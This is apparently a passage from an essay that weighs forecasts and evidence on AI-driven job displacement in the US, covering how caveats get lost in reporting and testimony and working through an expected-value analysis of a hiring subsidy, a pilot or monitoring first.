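In late June 2026, a few weeks after its monthly figure fell, Goldman raised its estimate of the share of US jobs AI could displace to over 9 percent, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). Briggs expects this to happen over about ten years. Fifteen million jobs in ten years is 125,000 a month, five times the 25,000 Goldman attributed to substitution in April. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how much displacement speeds up, and the estimates for 2022–2026 contain almost no information about that.

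In *Workforce in motion*, the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million American workers may need to leave declining occupations in the next decade. Its range is 6 to 16 million, depending on how quickly companies adopt automation and how that affects demand for labor. The range is more useful than the single figure because it shows how much the estimate depends on those two assumptions. The estimate covers automation in general, so it is not directly comparable with Goldman's figure.

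The rise in unemployment implied by a forecast like this depends heavily on how quickly people lose their jobs and how long they take to find new ones. If 125,000 people lose their jobs each month and each needs three months to find another, about 375,000 are out of work at any time, which adds 0.2 percentage points to the unemployment rate. If 5 million of the 15 million lose their jobs in a single bad year, and finding work takes six months, the rate rises by about 1.5 points.

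Briggs expects something closer to the second case. He finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Goldman expects the present market, with little hiring and few layoffs, to last another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). The US has not had a recession since ChatGPT's release, so no study of this period can test whether AI layoffs will come in a downturn. Tying layoffs to a downturn also makes the forecast hard to refute, since a year with few layoffs counts as a delay.

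Economists at the Swiss bank UBS are less worried. They doubt that AI will cause a simple or lasting rise in unemployment, and expect people to change occupations more often, with occasional disruption. The evidence so far is compatible with both their forecast and Briggs's.

### How caveats get lost

The OECD runs a public monitor of incidents in which AI has caused harm. One entry, titled *Generative AI Use by Students Causes Significant Decline in Academic Performance in China*, covers the study of Chinese secondary-school pupils. The study's results have several possible explanations besides AI. The entry's text, which the site labels as AI-generated, states that AI use "directly leads to a significant decline in exam performance" but describes the harm as "indirect" in the next sentence.

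The entry also gives the loss as "up to 20%", although 20 percent was the study's average estimate for monthly exams. The AI-written explanation refers to "the article", so it apparently summarizes a news story rather than the study. According to a disclaimer, readers should not treat the entry as the OECD's official view. But the monitor still classifies the study as an incident, meaning harm that has already happened, so anyone who counts incidents will include it.

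Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, treated the evidence more carefully when he testified to the US Senate banking committee in June 2026. His written statement, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, covers both the payroll study and its critics and mentions possible confounders, but it leaves out some qualifications.

He used the August 2025 version of the payroll study and told the senators that the declines remain after controlling for "firm-time effects like interest rate changes". That control doesn't help if a firm facing higher borrowing costs cuts its junior office jobs first. Two months after the hearing, the same firm-adjusted estimate shrank by more than half when the data were corrected.

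He also said that the Danish study found "precise zeros across every occupation". That describes the average estimate better than the estimates for single occupations, which were much less precise. A senator could easily have left too confident in both the study that found an effect and the one that found none.

Rinehart also thinks chatbots have flooded employers with applications, which makes it harder to tell who really wants a job. Beginners lack the references and past work that experienced applicants can rely on. If he is right, AI is hurting young workers without doing any of their work. Retraining them for less exposed occupations would then achieve little, while internships or other ways to prove themselves might help a lot. Choosing a remedy therefore requires knowing how AI caused the decline, as well as whether it did.

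### Act, target or measure

Equitable Growth, a Washington research group, calls exposure scores conjecture but still wants action now. In *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, it says uncertainty about the pace of job losses is "no excuse" for failing to pass policies that help workers today. These positions are consistent if the help doesn't depend on the scores. Unemployment insurance, for instance, pays people who have lost a job whatever the reason, and it costs little extra if the losses never come. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, would instead put full employment first and use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in care and education.

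Exposure estimates are harder to use in programs that choose recipients by occupation. The Luxembourg research institute LISER warns against basing labor-market interventions on any one AI model's exposure estimates. A retraining grant for "highly exposed" workers could go to one in seven workers or to half of all workers, depending on which model's ratings are used. LISER recommends publishing a range of estimates, but a ministry can't use a range to determine whether a particular accountant qualifies.

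Rinehart asks Congress for scenario planning and better data. Official statistics usually show whether someone has a job but not whether AI has changed it. He wants the government to link university, workforce and job-posting records so that researchers can follow people and ideas into firms. Monroe (2026) describes what the federal government already collects in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*. The most valuable addition would probably be a record of which employers use AI, linked to the ages and occupations of their staff. Denmark has something close to this, but the main American studies lack it.

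Better data take years to collect, though, and a graduate who can't find a first job in 2026 won't benefit from a good data set in 2029. The next example therefore accounts for how much harm waiting would do.

### A decision with two kinds of error

Suppose a government is considering a $10 billion subsidy for employers who hire beginners in office jobs. If employers have stopped hiring beginners because of AI, the subsidy will prevent $25 billion in losses. If they have stopped because of a slump that is already ending, they would hire beginners again anyway, and the subsidy will achieve nothing.

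Launching the program when AI isn't the cause wastes $10 billion. Doing nothing when AI is the cause forgoes a net benefit of $15 billion. If p is the probability that AI is the cause, launching has an expected value of

15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10

in billions of dollars. This is positive only if p is above 40 percent.

The government can also wait a year, run either a pilot in a few regions or a better survey, and launch the full program only if the result is positive. By then the subsidy would prevent only $20 billion in losses, so its net benefit would be $10 billion. The pilot costs $0.5 billion. It has an 80 percent chance of detecting that AI is the cause if it is, and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm if it isn't. The survey costs $0.05 billion, with a 50 percent chance of detection and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

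| Probability that AI is the cause | Launch now | Pilot first | Monitor first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −8.75 | −1.05 | −0.28 | Do nothing |
| 20% | −5.00 | +0.30 | +0.55 | Monitor |
| 40% | 0.00 | +2.10 | +1.65 | Pilot |
| 70% | +7.50 | +4.80 | +3.30 | Launch |

At 20 percent, the evidence is far too weak to justify the full program, but monitoring is worth the money. Between about 27 and 53 percent, the pilot is the best choice. Spending a little to find out whether AI is the cause does not require proof first.

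Whether the pilot is worth running can depend on the cost of delay. If waiting a year would forfeit $13 billion instead of $5 billion, the value of the pilot at 40 percent falls from +$2.1 billion to about −$0.5 billion. Two people who agree about the payroll study can therefore disagree about policy if one thinks a bad start damages a career for decades and the other thinks most graduates catch up.

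A pilot also lets the government assign the subsidy at random, by drawing lots to decide which regions get it first. If more young people find lasting work in those regions than in the others, the subsidy is useful even if researchers never settle why hiring fell. Drawing lots among regions is better than drawing them among individuals, because a subsidized graduate might take a job from an unsubsidized one nearby.

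RAISE US, whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, is already planning pilots. It has more than $500 million for training and other programs, starting with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Simply comparing those four states with the rest of the country would again introduce selection into adoption, because states that volunteer probably differ from those that don't. A lottery for program places within each state would avoid this.

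Schools can often make a decision like this with less at stake. A teacher who suspects that her pupils are using chatbots to do their homework can have them write one essay a month in class instead. If the Chinese estimate is far too high, the pupils have lost an hour or two of lessons, and she can go back to setting the essay as homework the next term.
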